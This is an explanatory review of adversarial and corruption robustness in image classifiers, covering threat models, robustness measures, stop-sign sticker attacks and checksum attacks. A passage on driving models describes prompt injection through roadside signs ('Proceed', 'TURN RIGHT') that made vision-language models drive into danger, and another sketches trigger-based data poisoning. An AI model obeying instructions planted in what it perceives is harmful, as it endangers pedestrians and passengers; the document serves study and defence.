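# Adversarial robustness and corruption robustness in machine learning

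## Background: faults, attacks and the ways a model can be disturbed

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when something disturbs it. Two research fields study it. Corruption robustness deals with disturbances that arise independently of the system they affect, such as fog, a worn sensor, a faulty memory chip or a typing mistake. Adversarial robustness deals with disturbances that someone has searched for to make a particular system fail. The fields differ in their definitions, mathematics and tests, and a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

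Both chance disturbances and deliberate attacks can affect a program that recognises road signs from a car's camera. Fog may obscure a stop sign, mud may dry on the lens, or a bit may flip in the memory that holds the program's numbers, turning a stored 0 into a 1. Somebody may also put black and white stickers on the sign, in an arrangement computed to make the program answer "speed limit 45". Any of these can produce the same wrong answer, but only the stickers were designed by testing arrangements on the program, or a copy of it, and adjusting them until the program failed.

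### What the classifier computes

The sign recogniser is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Its input is a digital image, which is a list of numbers. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard representation of height × width × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, where the three numbers at each point give the strength of red, green and blue. A sign cropped to 28 by 28 pixels is therefore a list of 2,352 numbers.

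Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A neural network multiplies and adds its input numbers in many successive layers, and the multipliers, called weights, determine the output. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts with random values, runs labelled images through the network and scores each output with a loss function, whose value rises as the output gets worse. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For an image of a stop sign, the loss is 0.11 if the network assigns that label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it assigns 10%.

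The procedure then computes the gradient to find which way to move each of perhaps millions of weights. The gradient contains one slope for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A short step against all the slopes lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute a slope for every pixel value, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Natural corruptions such as fog also change the pixels, but they don't use the gradient to do so.

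Engineers judge the finished classifier on test data, which they keep out of training. For *CURE-TSR*, a large collection of road-sign images, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) divided 49 video sequences into roughly 70% for training and 30% for testing. Dividing whole sequences helps because neighbouring frames show almost the same picture of the same sign, and a network tested on near-copies of its training images could score well by memory alone. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built two sign classifiers, which reached a clean accuracy of 91% on a set of American signs and 95.7% on a set of German ones, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*.

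### How large is a change?

Research on attacks usually restricts the attacker to small changes, and so it needs a measure of size. Let δ be the list of differences between the altered image and the original, with one entry for each number in the image. Two measures are in general use:

- the l2 distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- the l-infinity distance, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

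The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension for each number in the image. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any one of those numbers.

Attackers are usually limited to an l-infinity distance of 8/255. The denominator is 255 because pixel values are commonly divided by 255 to put them between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest). In the original units, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 2,352 numbers at once, choosing separately whether to raise or lower each one.

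The two distances can rank the same changes in opposite order. If every number in the small sign image shifts by the full 8 steps, the l-infinity distance is 0.031 and the l2 distance is 0.031 × √2352, or about 1.52. If instead a single red value jumps from 0 to 255 and nothing else changes, both distances are 1. The single-value change is therefore smaller than the faint shift of the whole image in l2 distance, but about 32 times as large in l-infinity distance.

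Neither number measures what a driver would notice. Haze that brightens the whole picture by 40 steps is five times the 8/255 budget, but the sign may still be easy to read. A black sticker on a white letter changes some values by nearly the full 255. Both changes exceed the standard budget, so people who study haze and stickers have had to describe the permitted changes in other ways.

### Weather, dirt and stickers on the same sign

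Temel and colleagues described their image corruptions by how they made them. They used video-effects software to add haze, dirt on the lens and ten other conditions to their test images, each at five severities. Their haze combines a partly opaque gradient with changes in blur, exposure, brightness and contrast, and they placed it by hand in each frame to give an impression of depth. For a related set of road-sign videos, *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) describes the dirt as dusty-lens images laid over the scene. The severity levels for these videos are based on visual inspection. Level 1 leaves the signs as visible as before, and level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see.

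The effects on seven simple classifiers varied. Haze had little effect on a small neural network. Extra dirt did not always lower accuracy, since the new specks often missed the sign. Faults in video encoding, which push parts of the picture out of place, lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 30% even at the mildest level. These pictures were designed without using any classifier, and the same pictures can test any other classifier. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) distinguish common corruptions, which do not depend on a specific model, from effective adversarial noise, which depends on knowledge of one.

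Eykholt and colleagues started from the classifier. They had full access to its weights, and they had a computer look for the change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average of J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y\* )

Here f is the classifier, x is a photograph containing the sign, and J is the loss measured against y\*, the wrong label that the attacker wants. J is low when the classifier gives that label. M is a mask of zeros and ones that confines the change to sticker-shaped areas on the sign. The first term penalises large changes, measured by a distance of the kind defined above and weighted by λ, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The average is over photographs from many distances and angles and in different light, and T moves the stickers with the sign from one photograph to the next. To choose where to put the stickers, the researchers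 first optimised changes to the whole sign under a penalty that favours few changes, then looked at where the changes were concentrated.

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made a classifier give it the attacker's chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Ordinary disturbances such as weather, lighting and debris on the camera can spoil this kind of attack, so they designed the stickers by averaging over many photographs.

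A classifier in a laboratory is also much easier to attack than a car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks of this type, all meant to make a sign undetectable, on four commercial car models whose software they could not inspect. They computed the patterns on publicly available models and tested whether they also worked on the cars. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications. Yet some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. The researchers suspect that much of the gap arises because commercial systems, once they have detected a sign, keep the result until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore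 succeed at every moment when it could be detected, while making the system detect a false sign takes only one success.

### Four places where a disturbance can enter

The disturbances described so far mostly enter through the camera. Others can enter through the hardware that stores and runs the model, through the training data, or through the prompt, which is the text that a user or program gives a language model. Each kind can be accidental or deliberate.

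Among disturbances to the input, the accidental fault and the deliberate attack that most resemble each other both occur on the camera lens. The fault is dirt, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) presents the attack, a sticker with a pattern of dots that the attacker designs to fool a classifier. The attacker doesn't need to touch the road sign, and the dots are inconspicuous to someone looking at the camera's picture.

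A hardware fault can accidentally flip a bit in a stored weight, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a weight of 0.5 changes by less than one ten-millionth if its last bit flips, but becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the top bit of its exponent flips. Memory with error correction repairs some of these faults. An attacker who has found a way to disturb the memory picks the bits that do the most damage, which a random fault would hit only by chance.

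Training data can be mislabelled by accident. The survey of common corruptions lists non-expert labellers, ambiguous pictures and labels produced by another model as causes. A typical case would be a few speed-limit signs labelled "stop". An attacker who can contribute pictures might instead add stop signs that carry a small yellow mark, all labelled "speed limit 45". The trained classifier could then have excellent clean accuracy but fail whenever somebody puts a yellow mark on a stop sign.

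Newer driving systems that use a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images along with text, can be disturbed through the prompt. An operator who types "stop at the next sing" does this by accident. An attacker can do it deliberately with a road sign, because such a model can process the words on a sign as an instruction. In one example from an attack by Burbano and colleagues, a person held up a sign reading "Proceed" in front of a driving model while pedestrians were crossing, and the model correctly chose to stop. Showing the same word in slightly different colours made it go ahead. Their method searches over the sign's wording, colour, font, size and position, using only the model's responses to queries, and it succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases on the driving model.

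The four places overlap here because the hostile prompt arrives through the camera. In a test in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model given the command "Drive ahead" turned right because a roadside billboard read "TURN RIGHT". The test counts the billboard as a deceptive advertisement, but an honest one for a car park round the corner could use the same two words. Filtering out all writing in the scene would not be a sensible defence, because the model should act on some of it. In the same series of tests, an unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign that it should have obeyed.

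### Checksums, Murphy and Satan

Computer engineers encountered the difference between accidents and attacks long before they worried about neural networks. When one machine sends a message to another, noise on the line may flip some bits. The sender therefore computes a short number from the message, called a checksum, and attaches it. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the two numbers differ.

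This works extremely well against noise. In *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations*, Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues (2002) calculated how often a widely used family of 32-bit checksums, called cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), misses errors. Errors on communication lines tend to come in bursts. A 32-bit CRC catches any single burst of up to 32 bits and misses about one in 4.3 billion bursts of random errors longer than 33 bits. For eight-kilobyte blocks and the burst rates they assumed, they put the chance of an unnoticed burst below 10⁻⁴⁰.

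Someone who alters a message on purpose does not have to rely on chance to avoid detection by a checksum. Suppose a simple checksum splits the message into four-bit blocks and combines them by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The blocks 1010 and 0110 give the checksum 1100. If an attacker flips the last bit of the first block, the correct checksum becomes 1101. Its last bit would flip whatever the other block contained, so an attacker who knows which message bits to flip also knows which checksum bits to flip.

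The CRC also has this property, since the checksum of two messages combined by XOR is the XOR of their checksums. Sheinwald and colleagues mention it as a convenience, because a network device that rewrites the address on a packet can correct the checksum with little computation. In *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner used the same property to attack WEP, the encryption scheme of early Wi-Fi. WEP combined the message and its CRC by XOR with a secret stream of bits. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted text, the same bit flips in the decrypted text. To change the message by Δ, the attacker flips the bits of Δ in the message part and the bits of CRC(Δ) in the checksum part. The receiver decrypts the result, recomputes the checksum and finds that it matches. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the original message.

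A more complicated public formula would not have fixed the flaw, because anyone who knows a complete message can compute any public formula from it. Borisov and colleagues recommended a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key shared only by the sender and receiver. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an *error detection code* detects "unintentional changes in the data", while a *message authentication code (MAC)* detects "both accidental and intentional modifications".

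The best-known names for the two situations, Murphy's computer and Satan's computer, come from the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham. Their paper *Programming Satan's Computer* is about the short exchanges of messages that machines use to identify one another. They argued that a network in an enemy's hands amounts to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with the everyday job of programming Murphy's computer, named after the saying that whatever can go wrong will. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), the security writer Bruce Schneier explained that Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, while Satan's has an intelligent adversary inside it.

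Anderson and Needham describe a British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check PINs while the central computer was busy at night. Random damage to the strip would most likely have produced a card that did not work. But a thief with a card-writing machine kept the PIN and replaced the account number with somebody else's, and the cash machine paid out from the victim's account because nothing tied the PIN to the account. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Another flaw they discuss, in a protocol Needham had helped to design, was found only after seventeen years. They hoped that learning to design against an adversary, which they called programming Satan's computer, would also help engineers deal with random faults, or Murphy's computer. Whether this holds for machine learning is an open experimental question.

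Authentication codes, the remedy from cryptography, only partly solve the problem. They work because the receiver can reject any message that differs from the original by even a single bit. This suits the classifier's stored weights, which should stay exactly as they were, provided that the system checks them often enough. The codes are less useful for training data, because a contributor with a valid key can still supply a wrong label. A valid code proves only who supplied the picture, not that its label is right. The codes do nothing about the stickers on the stop sign, which are there before the camera records anything. The system also can't require an exact match with an original picture, because the classifier has to accept the sign from every angle and in every light.

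## How the two kinds of robustness are defined

A classifier has to give the right answer for many versions of the same image, so researchers measure its robustness over a collection of altered images. They measure adversarial robustness by the worst result that any allowed change can produce, and corruption robustness by the average result.

### Two formulas

The standard measure of adversarial robustness is adversarial risk, an expected maximum loss. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a definition equivalent to this one:

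adversarial risk = E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier and L is the loss. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all changes with an l-infinity norm of at most 8/255. E is the expectation, or average, over images drawn at random from the data. The formula gives the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, averaged over images.

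For accidental disturbances, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed an expected accuracy:

corruption robustness = E over c from C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Corruption robustness is defined over a set C of corruptions, such as blur or fog, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world. It is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after a corruption is applied, averaged over the corruptions in C and weighted by their probabilities. The testers choose C without looking at the classifier.

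The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a test has four images and 100 allowed changes, all equally likely. No change fools the classifier on image A, one fools it on B, 50 fool it on C and all 100 fool it on D. Under a random change, the classifier is right in 249 of 400 cases, or 62%. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under the worst allowed change, is only 25%, because A is the only image on which no change fools it. B counts as a failure just as D does, even though only one of the 100 changes fools the classifier on B.

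Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast their definition with a formula for adversarial robustness in which the attacker minimises P( f(x + δ) = y ) over small changes δ. Read literally, the formula makes the attacker pick a single δ and add it to every image. If one change fools the classifier only on the first of two images and another only on the second, an attacker who must use one of them for both images fools it once, while an attacker who can choose a change for each image fools it twice. Most research on attacks lets the attacker choose a change for each image, as does the formula for adversarial risk.

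Both measures compare the classifier's output with the correct label of the original image. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, list two other conventions: counting every change in the output as an error, or comparing the output with the true label of the altered image. If someone turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 and the classifier outputs "8", the output is wrong by the original label but right by the new one. Researchers seldom have labels for altered images, so they usually restrict attackers to changes so small that the true label should stay the same.

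The average loss is much easier to measure than the maximum. A few hundred or thousand random draws give a good estimate of the average, but they may all miss the worst case. Computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard in general for the usual distance limits, meaning that nobody knows how to do it quickly in every case. Researchers instead run an attack and report the highest loss it finds. The true adversarial risk can be higher, so a published robust accuracy can fall when somebody invents a better attack.

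An average over corruptions has a different weakness, because it depends on which corruptions are included. ImageNet-C, the best-known test set of this type, gives fifteen kinds of corruption equal weight, although poor light is more common in practice than frosted glass. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate varies a lot with the corruptions chosen. Some corruptions overlap, meaning that networks that resist one also tend to resist the other, so a test set with many overlapping corruptions covers less than their number suggests.

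### Four differences that usually come together

An attacker typically designs an adversarial perturbation to make a particular model err, choosing the worst of the small changes available. A corruption typically happens by accident, does not depend on the model, is often large, and represents an average case. These four properties can vary independently.

Robustness can be defined by the maximum or the average loss over a set of permitted changes to an input. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, measured both for the same classifier on small photographs that they flipped, rotated by up to 10 degrees, rescaled by up to 10% and cropped by up to 4 pixels. The average loss was 0.45 over random combinations of these changes and 5.63 over the worst combination they found for each photograph.

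Tailoring an input to a classifier does not require finding the worst case. Eykholt and colleagues tailored their stop-sign stickers to one classifier by optimising an average over many photographs. If someone showed the same stickers to a different classifier, the stickers would not be tailored to that classifier.

Both kinds of robustness can involve small or large changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define perturbation robustness, the probability that a classifier gives the same label before and after a slight, common change, such as a slide of one pixel to the left. The measure averages over these changes, which are not tailored to the classifier. It measures only consistency, so a classifier that gives every picture the same label gets a perfect score. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used large changes to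 attack a classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues changed the background but left the digit legible, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that either a vandal or the wind can knock over a stop sign. The camera may record the same picture in both cases. Engineers can also search for the worst case when they expect no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search might find it. If a powerful search finds no failure, that is strong evidence that chance will not cause one either.

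### Threat models

Adversarial risk has a definite value only once the set Δ and the attacker's knowledge are specified. These assumptions make up the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the example of the stickers on the stop sign, the attacker wanted the classifier to output a chosen wrong label, had complete access to its weights, and could put printable patches on the sign.

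An attack is targeted if the attacker needs the model to output a particular label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Attackers have different goals because some errors benefit them more than others. For example, a malware author wants a detector to classify the malware as harmless, and gains nothing when the detector blocks a harmless program.

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model and its defences, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists grey-box access, which lies between these, and no-box access, where the attacker has no knowledge and cannot query the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep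 a small secret, like the key for a message authentication code, as long as it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

An attacker's capabilities include the changes they may make and how much computing they may use. When the limit on changes is a distance, researchers call it the perturbation budget and write it as ε (epsilon). Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish attackers who must alter an image they are given from those who can choose one or make one from scratch.

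The order in which the attacker and defender move also matters. If the attacker has to settle on a method before the defender builds the model, the method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. Mathematically, the attack is then much like a corruption, even if the attacker is hostile. An attacker who moves second can adjust the method to the finished model, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Most research on defences assumes that the attacker moves second.

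Carlini and colleagues want a threat model even when security is not the purpose, because a claim of robustness is otherwise hard to test. "This model is robust" is too vague to refute, but a single counterexample would refute "No change with an l2 distance of up to 1.5 fools this model on these images". An attack that uses a different distance may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute that claim.

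### Do small budgets describe real attackers?

In well over fifty papers on defences, Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image and may change it by a small distance. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would have to obey such rules. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

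- An attacker may have to make a change that nobody could notice, even next to the original. They found no convincing real case.
- An attacker may have to preserve the content. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally need to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers will put up with odd cropping.
- An attacker may only have to avoid suspicion, like a banned visitor whose disguise has to pass both a face-recognition camera and the guards.
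- An attacker may need to deliver some particular content in any form, as senders of spam do.
- An attacker may be able to submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

The adversarial stop sign, a popular example in the literature, doesn't fit well with rules that limit an attacker to small changes. A vandal doesn't need to hide the change from other drivers and could put a bag over the sign. A self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway, because signs sometimes fall over.

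Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the classifier will get an ordinary image wrong. Many defences against small changes lower accuracy on unaltered images, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. Even crude alterations worked well on the digit classifier that had been trained against small changes. When the researchers drew a line across a digit at a random angle, and retried until the classifier made an error, they needed a median of six attempts.

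Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The right balance between clean and robust accuracy then depends on how often attackers are present. In one published comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that attackers later bypassed this type of defence. The threshold was therefore probably too low, since attackers must be present more often for a weaker defence to be preferable.

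Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the small-budget threat model is "highly limited" and does not perfectly match real threats. They defend it as a well-defined minimum because a system that fails this test almost certainly lacks robustness to realistic attacks, even though passing does not imply robustness to them.

The reply is most convincing when a real attacker can do everything the imagined attacker can. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, but someone putting a sticker on a road sign cannot, and most of the published sign attacks failed on commercial cars. The small-budget test is still useful for rejecting claims of robustness, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof of security.

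Robustness under one distance is weak evidence of robustness to small changes measured by another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, under several distances. Robustness was on average 12.3 percentage points lower than under the l-infinity distance alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. Models trained against l-infinity changes were consistently weakest against changes limited by l1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing the single score with a curve that shows how robustness changes as the budget grows. The curve doesn't depend on one arbitrary budget, but its shape can still depend on the distance.

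### Measures between the average and the maximum

Rice and colleagues argue that most people want something between the two extremes. An average can hide a rare but serious failure, while a maximum can depend entirely on a change that would practically never occur. Their measure joins the two with an adjustable number q:

q-norm of the loss = ( E over δ of [ loss(δ)^q ] )^(1/q)

The q-norm of the loss is computed by drawing perturbations δ at random from a stated distribution, raising each loss to the power q, averaging the results, and taking the q-th root. This norm combines losses and is separate from the l2 and l-infinity distances that limit the size of a perturbation.

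Suppose a random perturbation gives a loss of 1 with probability 0.001 and a loss of 0 otherwise. Since 1 to any power is 1, the average inside the brackets is always 0.001, and only the root changes. At q = 1 the result is 0.001, the ordinary average. At q = 10 it is 0.001^(1/10), or about 0.50, and at q = 100 it is about 0.93. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1, the maximum loss. A large q thus gives great weight to a failure that occurs once in a thousand draws.

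The limit is not always the maximum. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that the limit ignores any set of perturbations with probability zero. If a single exact pattern of pixel values fools the classifier, an attacker could use it, but a continuous random distribution has no chance of producing it, so the pattern does not affect the q-norm even in the limit.

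Rare failures also make the measure hard to estimate. In the example, 500 random draws contain no failure about 61% of the time, and the estimate is then zero for every q. To solve this, Rice and colleagues favoured perturbations with a high loss when sampling. They raised the strength of this preference in steps from 0 to q and took the geometric mean of the sampled losses. For a standard classifier at q = 1000, ordinary random sampling gave an estimate of 1.22 and their method gave 4.99. They treat the higher figure as more accurate because random sampling misses the regions of high loss.

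The experiment compared three classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. One classifier had ordinary training, one was trained on images with random noise, and one had adversarial training, in which the training procedure searches at each step for perturbations that raise the model's current loss. The final column gives the average loss under projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the gradient in repeated small steps. Lower values are better in every column.

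| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

On average, the adversarially trained classifier is the worst of the three, but it overtakes the ordinary one by q = 10 and is the best by q = 100. The choice of q can therefore decide which model ranks best, yet q has no obvious practical meaning. Robey and colleagues complain that its value has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model. An engineer can say how often a failure is tolerable, but would struggle to say whether a car needs q = 10 or q = 100.

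### Probabilistic robustness

The probabilistic robustness of an image is the probability that the model's output stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution. Images A to D in the earlier example have probabilistic robustness of 100%, 99%, 50% and 0%. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) explains that adversarial robustness concerns only whether this probability is below 100%.

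Wang and colleagues extended the idea from a single image to a whole classifier by averaging over images as well as perturbations. They call the result statistically robust risk:

statistically robust risk = E over (x, y) of [ E over x′ of [ L( f(x′), y ) ] ]

Here x′ is a randomly altered version of x. The formula replaces the maximum in adversarial risk with an average, which corresponds to q = 1. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the error rate on randomly altered inputs.

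They illustrate its use with a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. Suppose no permitted noise can fool one network on 80% of scans, but noise fools it half the time on the other 20%. That network is right 90% of the time overall. A second network that withstands 95% of random disturbances would be safer in a hospital with no attacker because it would misdiagnose fewer patients, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

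A network can have a good overall average and still fail constantly for a few patients. Robey and colleagues therefore apply a tolerance, ρ (rho), to each input separately. An input passes if the probability of an error is at most ρ, and the score is the share of inputs that pass. With a tolerance of 1%, images A and B pass and the score is 50%, between the robust accuracy of 25% and the average accuracy of 62%. For losses other than right or wrong, they use the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. In the example where a loss of 1 occurs once in a thousand draws, this level is 0 with a tolerance of 1% and 1 with a tolerance of 0.01%.

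Robey and colleagues also trained models for this measure by concentrating on the highest losses among random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 1%, they reported a lead of six percentage points over every other method they tried. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, later tested such methods on a larger scale. Their benchmark, PRBench, covers 222 models, seven datasets, ten network designs and 13 training methods, including standard training, several forms of adversarial training, and methods designed to improve probabilistic robustness.

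The following results are for one network design on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks. The last two columns give the average probability that a network still classifies an image correctly when uniform random noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.03 or 0.12.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
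|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The standard model withstands more than 97% of small random changes, yet an attacker limited to changes of a similar size can fool it on every image. The adversarially trained model scores highest under random noise, although its training did not target random noise. Zhang and colleagues also found this pattern with Gaussian and Laplace noise. They cautiously suggest that separate methods for improving probabilistic robustness may have little practical use, because adversarial training already provides it.

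That conclusion depends on which images are scored. The noise scores include only images that the model labels correctly before noise is added. Zhang and colleagues exclude the rest, arguing that a model that is consistently wrong is not robust in any useful sense. They criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including such images. However, Robey and colleagues' formula compares each output with the correct label, so an image that the model consistently mislabels counts as a failure, and excluding it removes that failure from the score.

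Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a model labels correctly both before and after a random change. For noise up to 0.03, this share is 93.3% for the model trained on uniform noise, 92.6% for the standard model and 83.5% for the adversarially trained model. At 0.12, the adversarially trained model does better than the other two, with 79.5% against 66.4% for uniform noise and 44.6% for standard training. But a model trained on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6% at 0.12, and its clean accuracy is 93.32%. Someone who expects only random noise would therefore do at least as well with the Gaussian noise model as with the adversarially trained one at either noise level.

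## Why random noise and worst-case changes differ so much in size

The standard network in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark withstood nearly all small random changes but failed on every image under attack. Much of this gap comes from the number of values in an image. When thousands of values change at random, their effects on the network's output mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose the changes so that their effects add up.

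### A linear classifier

The cancellation is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier with two labels. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "stop" and a negative score means "speed limit". The points where the score is zero form a flat decision boundary. Adding a change δ to the image moves the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

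To lower a stop sign's score as much as possible, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε subtracts ε from every number with a positive weight and adds ε to every number with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, for a total of ε‖w‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) uses this formula in a proof about how many training examples a robust classifier needs.

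If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by ε, the average effect on the score is zero. Because the tosses are independent, the variances of their effects add up to ε²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²), so the score typically moves by the square root of this, ε‖w‖₂.

The attacker's advantage over chance is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. It is greatest, at √n, when all the weights have the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the advantage can reach about 55. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, it is about 44. If only one weight differs from zero, the ratio is 1, and the attacker gains nothing by coordinating changes across the image.

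For example, suppose all 3,072 weights are 1 or −1 and the image has a score of 20. With the usual budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower the score by 96, while changes with random signs typically move it by 1.7. The attacker could change the label by moving each input value less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Changes with random signs would have to be about 92 steps for their typical effect to reach 20.

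With an l2 budget, the attacker's advantage over random noise is a factor of √n, whatever the weights are. The attacker makes the whole change in the direction of the boundary. A random change of the same length spreads over n perpendicular directions, only one of which affects the score, so the part along that direction is typically 1/√n of the total length.

Over a short enough distance, a neural network's loss changes almost linearly, with the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proves that, for many standard network designs at the start of training, the l1 norm of this gradient grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions. In the paper's experiments, this relationship persisted after training, so an l-infinity attacker can raise the loss more on larger images with the same maximum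 change per pixel.

### Curved boundaries

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the l2 result to curved boundaries and also studied attackers with only partial control. In their semi-random noise model, m directions are chosen at random, and the attacker finds the shortest change that alters the label using only those directions. Setting m to 1 gives random noise, and setting it to n, the number of input dimensions, gives an ordinary attack. For a linear classifier, the length needed is about √(n/m) times the distance to the boundary. An attacker with a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as one with all of them.

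The theorem for curved boundaries requires the boundary to be flat enough that a ball of a certain size fits against every point of it, from both sides. The ball's radius must be at least about 5n/m times the distance from the image to the boundary, where n is the number of values in the image and m is the number of random directions in which the image can be changed. The length of the change needed to cross the boundary then stays between roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times the prediction for a flat boundary, as long as m is in the hundreds or more. If m is 1% of n, the radius must be about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, it must be over 750,000 times that distance.

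Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. When an attack could use only 1% of the directions, the change it needed was on average 10.4 to 11 times as long as the shortest attack, where the theory predicted 10. They could not measure the boundaries' curvature in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices through one network's boundaries looked flat enough for the theorem to apply down to about 0.1% of the directions. The evidence is therefore strongest for partly random attacks, and support for the full factor of √n for pure noise comes more from the linear case.

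In one experiment, researchers hid a message in a photograph. They allowed only changes that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions, which left one direction of change for every 228 dimensions of the image. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

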